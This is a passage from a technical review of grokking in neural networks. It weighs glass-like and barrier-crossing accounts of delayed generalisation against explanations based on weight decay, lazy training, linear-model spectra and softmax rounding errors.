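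The training error in that run could not reach zero, because a linear network cannot memorise random variation in its examples. Ersoy and Wiesner regard this as evidence that grokking does not require memorisation. They add that the term "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms, which seems likely. Noise-driven escape cannot explain the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, because their full-batch training had no random noise.

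Other accounts also give noise a smaller role. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) concludes that heat-like noise alone is not enough for a network to leave the memorising state. On this account, the network leaves that state only once enough gradient variance has built up to lift a stability limit that depends on a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Generalisation then depends on how an adaptive optimiser channels the noise into particular directions.

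*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes the plateau as a metastable regime. It reports that training moves mostly within a few directions while the loss surface curves more and more steeply in the others, until the network escapes and generalises. This curvature confines the path without blocking it, so the evidence is compatible with slow movement along a valley floor, with no barrier to cross.

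Measuring the loss between two networks would give more direct evidence. Opus and Lu describe an experiment in which other researchers disturbed networks during the plateau and compared them with undisturbed ones. The barriers in test loss between each pair shrank towards zero. Opus and Lu note that each pair came from a single training run, so the result does not show whether independent runs end up in separate valleys.

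### Testing for a transition by changing the size

A sharp change in one network does not prove a phase transition, because a gradual change can also look sharp. Physicists therefore compare systems of different sizes. Bi and colleagues used the prime in modular addition as the size. For each trained network they calculated m, the logarithm of the ratio of the variation in its internal signals carried by the five strongest patterns to the variation carried by all the others.

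A first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and training fractions from 15 to 80 per cent. A second concentrated on six primes from 149 to 397 and fractions between 36 and 46 per cent. To locate the transition they used a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard quantity in the study of magnets:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote averages over the 50 runs at each setting. If a transition exists, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same training fraction. They crossed near 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.418 in the second, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

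The growing differences between runs near the crossing were their evidence against a gradual change. A power law fitted the growth better than a curve that levels off, with a relative likelihood of about 300 to 1 in the first sweep and 4,400 to 1 in the second. The comparison used only one formula for levelling off, and the largest prime was less than eight times the smallest. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results, but their transitions occurred at somewhat larger training fractions.

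The Binder cumulant, U, can also distinguish a first-order transition from a continuous one. If all the runs end with the same m, U is +0.67. If a fifth of them end in an ordered state with a large m and the rest end with m close to zero, U is −0.67. The coexistence of two states, which marks a first-order transition, can therefore drive U well below zero. In the first sweep, the lowest value of U extrapolated to zero for infinitely large primes, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second, it extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order transition.

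But the negative value came mainly from the two largest primes, and the runs' values of m formed a single hump rather than two groups. A single lopsided hump can also make U negative, so Bi and colleagues left the order of the transition open. Larger primes would help, but the network's size was fixed in these runs, so a large enough table would test the network's capacity as well as its training.

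### How these findings fit together

The studies looked for barriers in different quantities:

| Study | System | Quantity | Barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher–student perceptron | One neuron, weights ±1 | Overlap with the teacher | Yes, over a range of data |
| Rubin and colleagues | Two layers, in a heat bath | Alignment of one hidden unit | Yes, near the transition |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | Three linear layers with a weight penalty | Strength of one pattern | Yes, caused by the penalty |
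| Bi and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | Concentration of internal signals | Order of transition unresolved |
| Zhang and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Training loss and test accuracy | None found |

A barrier in a single unit may not show up in an entropy map of the whole network. Suppose a network has 1,000 hidden units, each of which has to cross a barrier to start following the rule, and test accuracy rises with the number that have crossed. There is one way for no unit to have crossed, 1,000 ways for one and 499,500 ways for two, and the number keeps rising smoothly until half the units have crossed. If each cell of the map covers several such steps, the map shows a smooth climb, even though each unit still has to wait to cross its own barrier. Rubin and colleagues describe a mixed phase of this kind, in which some units have switched and others have not.

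The maps leave out weight decay, so they could also miss a barrier that comes from it. In the linear network, the barrier comes entirely from the weight penalty, and when β = 0 the loss for a pattern is a simple bowl.

The amount of data can differ too. The perceptron's metastable peak disappears once there are enough examples, so a first-order transition at one training fraction is compatible with a barrier-free path at a larger one. Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the table, which is above the 0.42 that Bi and colleagues found for addition. The two studies used different architectures and primes, so the fractions are only roughly comparable.

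The maps show no barrier, which is still some evidence against one that the whole network must cross at once. The perceptron has a barrier of this kind. Its accuracy on new examples depends only on its overlap with the teacher, so a map with test accuracy on one axis would show the gap next to the teacher. If the transformer had a similar barrier, the maps should have shown it too, provided that the sampling was thorough. The maps could most easily have missed barriers that belong to single units or come from weight decay.

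Ersoy and Wiesner's prediction about batch size can help distinguish barrier crossing from slow movement without barriers. If noise carries the network over a barrier, doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate should square the exponential factor in the delay, and full-batch training should prevent the escape. If weight decay or a weak gradient moves the network steadily along a slope, the delay should depend much less on the batch size.

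## Does a network stuck in memorisation behave like an arrested glass?

Chan and colleagues tracked the weights of a grokking network through the delay before it generalised and concluded that memorisation is a glass-like arrested state. The weights do slow down enormously, but they are slowest after the network has generalised, and a network drifting steadily down a gentle slope would produce most of the same measurements.

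### Three measurements on one network

Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67 for 10,000 epochs and averaged the results of 20 runs. They used full-batch AdamW, so each epoch was a single step, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1. The network fitted its training examples by about epoch 100 and generalised at about epoch 3,000. They chose these settings because they gave the shortest delay between the two.

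Full-batch training is deterministic, so Chan and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the weights to see whether nearby training paths diverge. The noise was too weak to change the accuracy curves. They then measured three quantities.

Mobility is the distance that a layer's weights move in 20 epochs, averaged over the layers.

Chan and colleagues trained a network for a waiting time t_w, copied it, and continued training the copies, or replicas, with different noise. They then calculated the replica correlation, which is the correlation between the replicas' weights at the same epoch. It is 1 for identical replicas and 0 for unrelated ones.

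Path dimension compares the length s of the path that the weights have taken with the straight-line distance ΔR between its ends. Chan and colleagues fit the relation

ΔR² ∝ s^α

over a window of 20 epochs and define the dimension as 2/α. On a straight path ΔR equals s, so α is 2 and the dimension is 1. In a random walk, ΔR² grows in proportion to s, so α is 1 and the dimension is 2.

| Measurement | While fitting the examples | During the delay | After generalisation |
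| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobility | Falls from about 1 to 10⁻² | Keeps falling | Reaches about 10⁻⁴ near epoch 10,000 |
| Correlation of replicas split at epoch 0 | Falls | Stays level | Falls markedly |
| Correlation of replicas split at epoch 100 or 1,000 | Not applicable | Stays close to 1 | Falls slightly |
| Path dimension | Somewhat above 1 | Close to 1 | Gradually rises |

Chan and colleagues interpret the drop, plateau and second drop in the correlation as the two-step relaxation of a glass, and the correlation's dependence on waiting time as ageing. They take the low path dimension to mean that the network is confined to a narrow channel. Spin glasses, which have a plateau without cages, may be comparable. Kerr Winter and Janssen cite the explanation that the system is passing saddle points with very few downhill directions.

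### The slowdown continues after generalisation

Mobility fell throughout training and was lowest long after epoch 3,000. If generalisation were an escape from arrest, one might expect the weights to speed up when it happened. The slowing does not rule out a glass, since an ageing glass also keeps slowing as it approaches equilibrium, but low mobility is not specific to the memorising state. Chan and colleagues say that slow movement alone does not establish a glass, because a decaying learning rate would also cause it.

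With these settings, weight decay alone would shrink every weight by about 2 per cent in 20 epochs. In a layer with a weight norm of 10, that is a movement of 0.2, at least twenty times the mobility during the delay. The slowdown must therefore have happened because the loss gradient cancelled nearly all of the pull from weight decay, which fits poorly with the idea that the network had lost its driving force.

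By rounded figures, the network's weights also changed only a little as it went from memorising to generalising. Even if mobility had stayed at 10⁻² for the whole delay of about 2,900 epochs, each layer would have moved by at most about 1.5 on average, similar to the distance it covered in the first few dozen epochs. If a layer with a weight norm of 10 moved by 1.5, its new weights would still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the old ones.

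### A straight path is the opposite of a cage

Weeks and Weitz, in *Subdiffusion and the cage effect studied near the colloidal glass transition*, used a microscope to track several thousand tiny plastic spheres in a suspension so dense that each sphere was caged by its neighbours. When they measured movement over intervals close to the time that cages take to rearrange, a sphere that had moved a short distance in one interval moved back, on average, by 26 per cent of that distance in the next.

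From this they estimate how the squared displacement grows with time t. It grows as t^γ, with

γ ≈ 1 + ln(1 − 0.26)/ln 2 ≈ 0.57

If path length grows in proportion to time, the formula of Chan and colleagues gives this motion a dimension of 2/0.57, or about 3.5. The dimension would be much higher in the middle of the plateau, where spheres moved back by nearly half the distance. Chan and colleagues describe the dimension as lying between 1 and 2, a range that excludes caged motion.

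A dimension near 1 is therefore evidence against caging by thermal motion, but not against every kind of glass, because a glass at absolute zero also moves downhill without wandering. Any other system on a smooth slope does the same, so the measurement cannot distinguish such a system from a glass at absolute zero.

Two features of the method also favour a dimension near 1. The window of 20 epochs covers less than 1 per cent of the delay, and a gently curving path looks straight over such a short stretch. Adam's usual settings average the gradient over roughly the last ten steps, which makes neighbouring steps similar. Chan and colleagues tried windows of up to 500 epochs, but found that these hid the early changes. They regard the dimension as a local measure and note that it is sensitive to the window size.

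The later rise in dimension may occur because the steady drift of the weights weakens. Suppose that each epoch moves the weights 10 units in a fixed direction and 1 unit in a random direction. After 20 epochs, the drift has moved them 200 units and the random steps about 4.5, so the path is almost straight. If the drift weakens to 0.1 units per epoch, it moves them only 2 units in 20 epochs, and the path is mostly a random walk. The dimension rises even though the noise is unchanged and no new route has opened. Chan and colleagues instead attribute the rise to several nearby minima that the network can explore once it has generalised.

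### When do replicas separate?

Waiting time makes the clearest difference between replicas split at epoch 0 and those split at epoch 100. The network had already fitted its examples by epoch 100, so this comparison mainly contrasts early training with everything that follows, and ordinary networks also age during the early descent. Evidence of ageing within the memorising state would have to come from comparing replicas split at epochs 100 and 1,000, but both sets stayed close to a correlation of 1.

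Ordinary image classifiers become less sensitive to disturbances in much the same way. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 with the same batches in the same order, and disturbed one network of each pair. When they changed a single weight at the start, the two networks ended at solutions with a loss barrier on the straight line between them. The same small disturbances had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, it took a disturbance about a tenth as large as the starting weights to produce a barrier. Most of the early gain in stability came while the learning rate was still rising, so a falling learning rate cannot explain it. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports an early chaotic phase followed by a stable one.

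*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that a language model's sensitivity to small disturbances differed greatly between two points in training. When two copies of the model were separated by a disturbance of relative size 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000, their updates differed by 96 per cent of their size 200 steps later, compared with 4 per cent for the same disturbance at step 4,000. Disturbing Adam's running averages instead of the weights gave a similar pattern, so the weights alone do not determine how sensitive a network is. None of these results depends on grokking.

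Physicists have a stricter test for replicas, because ageing also occurs without a rugged landscape. When a magnet cools quickly below the temperature at which its spins align, patches of aligned spins form and then grow more and more slowly. This process is called coarsening. Yin and Chakraborty, in *Slow dynamics and aging in a non-randomly frustrated spin system*, distinguish it from a glass with two correlations:

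- C compares a replica with its own arrangement at the moment of the split.
- Q compares two replicas with each other at the same later time.

They wait until C has fallen almost to zero, when each replica has lost all memory of the arrangement at the split. In a glass, Q also goes to zero, however late the split, whereas in coarsening it stays above zero because the replicas are still heading towards the same kind of order. *The Gonihedric Ising Model and Glassiness* (2007) explains that continued separation suggests a truly rugged landscape. Yin and Chakraborty found this separation in their model glass, where Q followed C towards zero. In a simple magnet that they split early, Q levelled off.

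Chan and colleagues report the equivalent of Q, but the test also needs C. If the weights moved as little as the mobility figures suggest, C would still be close to 1 at the end of the delay, and the test would be inconclusive. The limited results show replicas staying together, whereas the sign of a glass is that they keep moving apart. This is not decisive, because replicas inside a single valley of a very cold glass would also stay together for a long time.

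The timing is better evidence of how the delay ends. If each replica had to wait for a random kick to carry it over a barrier, and the replicas escaped independently after an average of 3,000 epochs, two replicas would typically escape about 3,000 epochs apart. Instead, the replicas split at epoch 100 or 1,000 stayed almost identical for a long time and separated only slightly, late in training. They seem to have followed nearly the same route to generalisation. In these runs the network did not depend on random kicks, but the added noise was deliberately too weak to affect training, and stronger noise could have a different effect.

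### Why compare answers instead of weights?

Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs. Suppose a network has two hidden units and adds their outputs. One unit takes x as input and the other takes y, so their input weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the units gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). The correlation between the two lists of four weights is −1, the lowest possible value. With 512 hidden units there are more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders.

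The order of the units matters little for replicas copied from one network, because each unit keeps its place in the copy. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of their separated pairs and found that this did not lower the barriers between them, so the two replicas in each pair probably did compute different things. Replicas that start from different random weights order their units differently, so comparing their weights directly is meaningless. Reordering the units can also go wrong, as it did for Opus and Lu.

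Comparing the networks' answers avoids the problem. Opus and Lu also made this comparison, using 16 independently initialised transformers trained on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 113. On the memorising plateau, two networks gave the same answer to 2.3 per cent of the unseen sums on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for independent random guesses. The memorising networks therefore shared little beyond their training examples. After grokking, every network answered every sum correctly, so the agreement was necessarily 100 per cent.

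### Memorising networks that disagree with confidence

*Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (Ma, 2026) makes much fuller use of such comparisons. In its task, a network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct answers are odd, odd, even, odd. A mistake in tracking any earlier digit makes the answer wrong, so later positions are harder. Ma trained transformers with about 27,000 weights, mostly on the 2,048 possible strings of 11 digits. Each string needs 12 answers, including a trivial one before the first digit.

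Ma writes each answer as a number σ between −1 and +1. The sign gives the network's choice and the size gives its confidence, with 0 meaning that the network is undecided. Averaging over strings and positions then gives three overlaps:

- The truth overlap is the average of σ times the correct answer, written as +1 or −1.
- The self-overlap is the average of σ², which measures confidence whether or not the answer is right.
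- The cross-overlap is the average of the product of two replicas' values of σ, which measures their agreement.

If two fully confident networks agree on six questions out of ten, their cross-overlap is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. The overlaps distinguish several kinds of behaviour that accuracy alone can confuse:

| Replicas | Truth overlap | Self-overlap | Cross-overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All have learned the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
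| All are undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All make the same confident mistakes | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Each makes its own confident guesses | About 0 | About 1 | Well below the self-overlap |

Ma trained 100 replicas on the same 64 strings, and all of them answered every training string correctly. On the last four positions of the other 1,984 strings, their accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Each replica was almost certain of its answers there (self-overlap 0.985), but two replicas typically agreed on only about 62 per cent of them (cross-overlap 0.235). Even the closest pair agreed on only about 72 per cent (cross-overlap 0.442), so no two replicas had learned the same function.

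This resembles a spin glass, in which each replica settles into its own arrangement and stays there. As training continued, each network's answers also stayed much closer to its own earlier answers than to those of other networks. A standard theory of spin glasses predicts that arrangements form groups nested within larger groups, but Ma found no such groups. The memorising networks were all roughly equally far from one another, like the states in a simpler model where each state's energy is an independent random number.

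The disagreement shows that many different functions fit the examples, but not that barriers or slow motion keep the networks apart. Replicas also end up with different answers in linear regression with more weights than examples, which has no barriers. Ma suggests studying a simpler model in which one could list every function that fits, to separate the effect of the available solutions from that of the training dynamics.

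A lack of information doesn't fully explain the problem either, because anyone who knew that each answer was the parity of some group of digits could find the exact rule from the 64 strings by solving linear equations. With 256 training strings and about 4,000 updates, the networks agreed with one another and with the rule on nearly all of the last four positions.

These networks do not match grokking exactly. Those trained on 64 strings did not generalise during the experiment. With larger training sets, accuracy on training strings and new strings rose at about the same time, without the long delay seen in grokking.

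### Networks that lose the rule and find it again

With the larger training sets, accuracy rose, collapsed and recovered, which the glass account does not predict. Ma trained 16 transformers on 1,280 strings for 600 epochs and counted a string as correct only if all 12 answers were right. Every network reached 80 per cent accuracy between epochs 65 and 337. All of them later fell below 50 per cent, which Ma calls a retreat, and then climbed back above 80 per cent.

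When a network retreats, it loses the later positions first and keeps the easier early ones. As it recovers, correct answers return at progressively later positions. It usually loses confidence and accuracy together. In 98 per cent of the measurements after a network first reached 80 per cent, its self-overlap and truth overlap differed by at most 0.05. In the memorising networks, the gap between the two overlaps was large and lasting.

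A larger experiment with 1,200 runs, also on 1,280 strings, shows how common this was by epoch 150:

| Outcome at epoch 150 | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Never reached 80 per cent | 21% |
| Reached it and never fell below 50 per cent | 12% |
| Fell below 50 per cent and was still there | 22% |
| Fell below 50 per cent and was back at 80 per cent or above | 35% |
| Fell below 50 per cent and was in between | 10% |

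On strings of 19 digits, every run that reached 80 per cent later fell below 50 per cent.

If the glass account were right, a network that reached the generalising equilibrium state should stay there, apart from small fluctuations. Rare departures would not seriously undermine the account, because a small system can occasionally leave its most probable state. But all 16 networks repeatedly left the generalising state, which is much harder to explain this way. Either that state did not dominate at these settings, or training was not moving the networks towards equilibrium.

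The retreating networks kept changing. Of those in retreat at epoch 100, only 38 per cent were still in retreat at epoch 150. Within 10 to 25 epochs, a retreating network's answers at the later positions were no more like its own earlier answers than like another replica's. This is rapid relaxation by the definition of relaxation time used for liquids. Ma nevertheless calls the retreating networks glass-like, because replicas in retreat also disagree with one another. Ma uses the term for the variety of functions that replicas learn, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for slow movement.

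The size of the training steps seems to be part of the cause. Ma trained 90 pairs of networks, with the two networks in each pair identical until they first reached 80 per cent accuracy, as 84 pairs did. One network in each pair then kept its learning rate, while the other's fell gradually to 2 per cent of its original value. At the constant rate, 56 of the 84 networks retreated and 59 had high accuracy at the end of training. At the falling rate, 29 retreated and 79 had high accuracy at the end. Large, noisy steps may have thrown the networks out of a good solution, or AdamW itself may have been unstable late in training, which Ma leaves open. The architecture also matters, as a convolutional network learned the rule from about a third as many strings as the transformer needed and stayed accurate afterwards.

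## Can the delay be explained without a glass?

Several groups have proposed causes for a slow drift like the one Chan and colleagues measured, and others have found delays in models too simple to have a glassy state. Their explanations overlap, and the simplest requires only weight decay.

### Shrinking weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues trained networks with the weight norm held at various fixed values and plotted the final losses against the norm. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at every norm above a certain value. With few training examples, the test loss curve was U-shaped and lowest at a moderate norm, w_c. A network with a norm well above w_c can therefore fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. The loss gradient there is almost zero, so the weights change mainly through weight decay, which pulls the norm towards w_c.

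Each step of decay multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. If nothing else acts on the weights, going from a norm w₀ to w_c takes

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

Halving the norm takes 0.693/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1 that is 693 steps, and with λ = 0.1 it is about 6,930. This is ordinary exponential relaxation with a single time scale, 1/(ηλ), which does not depend on how long the network has been training.

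Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a transformer learning addition modulo 113. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. A network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, with starting weights nine times their usual size, followed the same rule for weight decay between 0.1 and 1. At weaker weight decay it generalised sooner than the formula predicts, so some other effect must also have sped up generalisation.

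In a toy model of addition, Liu and colleagues found that the weight norm falls freely until the training loss starts to rise. The network then slides along the edge of the low-loss region, where the loss gradient cancels part of the decay. Both stages take a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), but the edge is steeper when there are fewer training examples, which slows the slide and accounts for the longer delays.

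In the network that Chan and colleagues studied, the loss gradient cancelled nearly all of the weight decay during the delay. If weight decay explains the delay, the network must have spent nearly all of that time in the sliding stage.

### Delays in hundreds of runs

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, set up 384 training runs of small networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The runs covered several widths H and training fractions D, with η from 0.001 to 0.03 and λ from 0.1 to 3. All used full-batch AdamW for up to 150,000 steps. In the 297 runs that generalised, the number of steps needed followed, roughly,

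T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

The formula accounts for 73 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of T. The training fraction has the largest effect, and doubling it cuts T to about a quarter. Making the decay ten times weaker lengthens T 4.4 times, whereas it would lengthen T tenfold if decay acted alone.

Other studies found exponents closer to −1. In *Omnigrok* the exponent for λ was about −1. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fitted −1.02 for η and −1.26 for λ in one-layer transformers. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reported times proportional to 1/(ηλ) wherever networks grokked in a large grid of runs on addition modulo 23.

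Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived the same dependence and checked it in 293 runs. They also found that the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the norm before generalisation to the norm after it. Their method predicts the delay from quantities available when the network has just memorised its examples, with an average error of 35 per cent.

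Part of the disagreement arises because Kataria measured T from the start of training, so it includes the time to memorise, which hardly depends on weight decay. If memorising takes 500 steps and the norm must then halve, the total is 1,193 steps at λ = 1 and 7,430 at λ = 0.1, a ratio of 6.2 instead of 10. The fit also leaves out 59 runs that had not generalised by step 150,000. Many of these had weak decay, so this probably flattens the dependence further.

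The exponent for the learning rate is weak evidence about the mechanism. When training follows a smooth path, halving the learning rate η doubles the number of steps for every part of the path, whatever the landscape looks like. An exponent near −1 would therefore fit a glass moving downhill in energy at zero temperature as well as it fits weight decay. Kataria's −0.50 fits neither, and may be due to the largest learning rates, at which some runs diverged.

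Activated escape would make the delay depend much more steeply on η. If a barrier equals the temperature at η = 0.03, and temperature is proportional to η, then lowering η to 0.001 makes the barrier thirty times the temperature. By the Arrhenius law, the wait would be about 4 trillion times longer, whereas Kataria's formula gives a factor of 5.5. These runs also had no batch noise to carry a network over a barrier. Noise may still matter when batches are small. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) reports that the time from memorising to generalising depends on batch size as well as on η and λ, though its theory assumes small learning rates and large batches.

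One of Kataria's results does point to something like a trap. Fewer than 60 per cent of the networks with λ = 0.1 generalised. In a sample of 14 runs that did show a delay, the norm at generalisation was typically 0.42 of the norm at memorisation. Free decay at η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 would shrink the norm that much in about 8,700 steps, so a limit of 150,000 should have been long enough. Kataria conjectures that when λ is below about 1, the memorising solution is a stable resting point of training. If so, waiting longer would not help, and neither slow relaxation nor free decay describes the runs that failed to generalise.

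### Does the norm have to fall?

Power and colleagues' best-known network generalised without weight decay, so shrinking weights cannot fully explain the delay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by controlling the norm during training. In ordinary runs on modular addition, their networks generalised at the same norm to within 1 to 2 per cent when the fraction of data used for training varied twofold. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The networks generalised at every multiple between 0.85 and 1.15, so no particular norm was necessary, but the time they took grew as e^(7.5ρ). Holding the norm 10 per cent higher roughly doubled the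 time. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them train freely changed it by no more than about 15 per cent, because training soon restored the usual norm.

This agrees with the fixed-norm entropy maps, where a small norm removed the delay. The exponential has the same form as the Arrhenius law, but these networks were trained on the full batch, without random noise. An exponential delay is therefore weak evidence of a barrier when it is plotted against something other than temperature.

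The growth slowed above ρ ≈ 1.25. Layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network, also altered the effect because it separates the size of the weights from the size of the output. Too much weight decay can prevent learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10 in nine of ten runs at a weight decay of 0.1 and in none at 1.0.

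### Costly and cheap circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay should favour the rule over the memorised answers. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers, and it is efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. The cross-entropy loss rewards large scores and weight decay penalises large weights, so together they favour the efficient circuit.

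A memorising circuit has to store something for each training example, while a generalising circuit needs the same weight however many examples there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memorising circuit needs 1 unit of weight per example and the generalising circuit needs 1,500 units in total. The memorising circuit then needs less weight with 1,000 examples but more with 4,000. If the network also learns the memorising circuit faster, then with 4,000 examples it will memorise first and later shift its weights to the generalising circuit.

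Varma and colleagues built a small simulation with hand-coded memorising and generalising circuits. It grokked when the generalising circuit was more efficient and slower to learn. When they made the two circuits equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared, and when they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the network never generalised.

They then derived untested predictions. A network that has generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough part of the original data, an effect they named ungrokking. Transformers trained on addition modulo 113 did this, and their test accuracy dropped at about the same number of examples whatever the strength of the weight decay. Near that critical number, at least 6 of 200 runs settled at a middling test accuracy, long after they had fitted their training examples.

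Ungrokking is strong evidence that the preferred solution depends on the amount of data, but it does not show that efficiency is the reason. The counting argument given earlier also implies that more networks can fit a smaller set of examples without implementing the rule, so the highest-entropy state could change in the same way. One could separate the two explanations by measuring the entropy of both kinds of solution at the critical number of examples.

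Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because it relies on weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, but more weakly. They also leave open why generalising circuits take longer to form, and the answer would have to account for the length of the delay.

### From fixed to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The weight norm rose throughout. They explain grokking in terms of features, the signals that a network's hidden units compute from the input.

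If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output f for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, a network behaves like linear regression on the features it started with. Multiplying the output by a large factor α makes training lazier, because the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by a given amount. With α = 100, the network can fit its examples while its features hardly change.

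Kumar and colleagues used a target that is the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. The number of examples needed to learn it grows in proportion to D² for a network with fixed features, but only in proportion to D for a network that learns its features. When the number of examples is between these two amounts, a lazy network first finds a solution that fits the training examples but fails on new ones. Its weights then slowly line up with the hidden combination, and the test loss falls.

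Reducing α shortened and eventually removed the delay, both in this task and in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition with AdamW. It also removed the delay on MNIST with the starting weight norm unchanged, which suggests that large starting weights delay generalisation by making training lazy.

When comparing different values of α, Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to keep the initial speed of fitting the same. This comes close to the test that the glass account lacks. The networks still generalise after very different delays, so the initial cooling rate cannot be what sets the delay. Supporters of the glass account could reply that changing α changes the material itself, like switching to a more sluggish liquid. They would then need an independent way to tell which networks are sluggish, which the feature account already provides.

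Later theory describes the slow stage in more detail. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts among solutions with zero training loss until it reaches one with learned features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* attributes this drift to weight decay. If so, the norm shrinks and the features change as part of the same process. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point, and lists smaller starting weights and larger target values among the ways to avoid it.

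Kumar and colleagues did not derive how long the transition takes, and they say the effect of adaptive optimisers such as Adam is poorly understood.

### A delay in a linear model

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) found a delay in a model whose loss has no barriers or competing valleys. A linear student with d weights learns to copy a linear teacher from N examples. Let r = d/N.

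The student's error has a component along each direction in weight space. That component shrinks at a rate proportional to ν, the amount by which the training inputs vary in that direction. The training loss also multiplies each squared component by ν, while the test loss weights all directions equally. An error in a direction with a tiny ν therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss and shrinks slowly.

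For random inputs the smallest ν is (1 − √r)². If an answer counts as correct when its error is below a strict threshold, test accuracy lags behind training accuracy by about

Δt ≈ ln[1/(1 − √r)] / [2η(1 − √r)²]

With η = 0.01 this gives:

| Weights per example, r | Smallest ν | Delay in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 716 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 56,400 |

The delay grows without limit as r approaches 1, much as the relaxation time of a fragile liquid seems to diverge at a temperature above zero. The delay grows because the examples barely determine the answer. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy model of addition. The numbers' internal representations relaxed towards an orderly arrangement at a rate set by the slowest direction, and that rate fell to zero when the training set held less than about 40 per cent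 of the addition table.

Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in accuracy can be an artefact, since the test loss falls smoothly and nothing special happens when it crosses the threshold. That conclusion does not fully apply to the original experiments, because the loss on held-out equations in Power and colleagues' division task rose before it fell.

With more weights than examples, only weight decay can remove error in directions the training set does not constrain. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) measured how fast it does so. At η = 0.05 and λ = 0.002, the error in these directions shrank at a rate of 0.0001 per step, exactly as the factor 1 − ηλ predicts. It shrank about 21 times faster when the same penalty was added to the loss under an optimiser with strong momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. An implementation choice can therefore change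 the delay by more than a factor of ten without changing the loss landscape.

Other simple models also grok. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found delays in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves, and made the delays longer by adding irrelevant inputs. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) gives a solvable model that groks without regularisation or limited numerical precision. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

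### Stopped by rounding errors

A memorising network can also stop learning for a reason unrelated to its loss landscape. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced some generalisation failures to the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one scores Δ higher than the other. Its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once Δ passes about 16, the computed probability is therefore 1, the loss is 0, and the gradient that would raise the correct score further is also 0. In 64-bit arithmetic this happens only when Δ reaches about 36.

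Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Generalisation stopped when these rounding errors set in, and got further with 64-bit arithmetic. With small training sets, the errors began before any generalisation, so the network only memorised. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows linearly produced grokking without weight decay, even as the weight norm increased.

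The large scores come from lowering the loss simply by scaling up all the weights, which leaves every answer unchanged. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates lined up strongly with this direction after memorisation. They then removed that part of the gradient at each step:

∇⊥L = ∇L − [(w · ∇L)/(w · w)] w

With this change, a transformer reached 100 per cent test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first memorising the training data. They argue that weight decay helps for a similar reason, since it pulls the weights back along the same direction.

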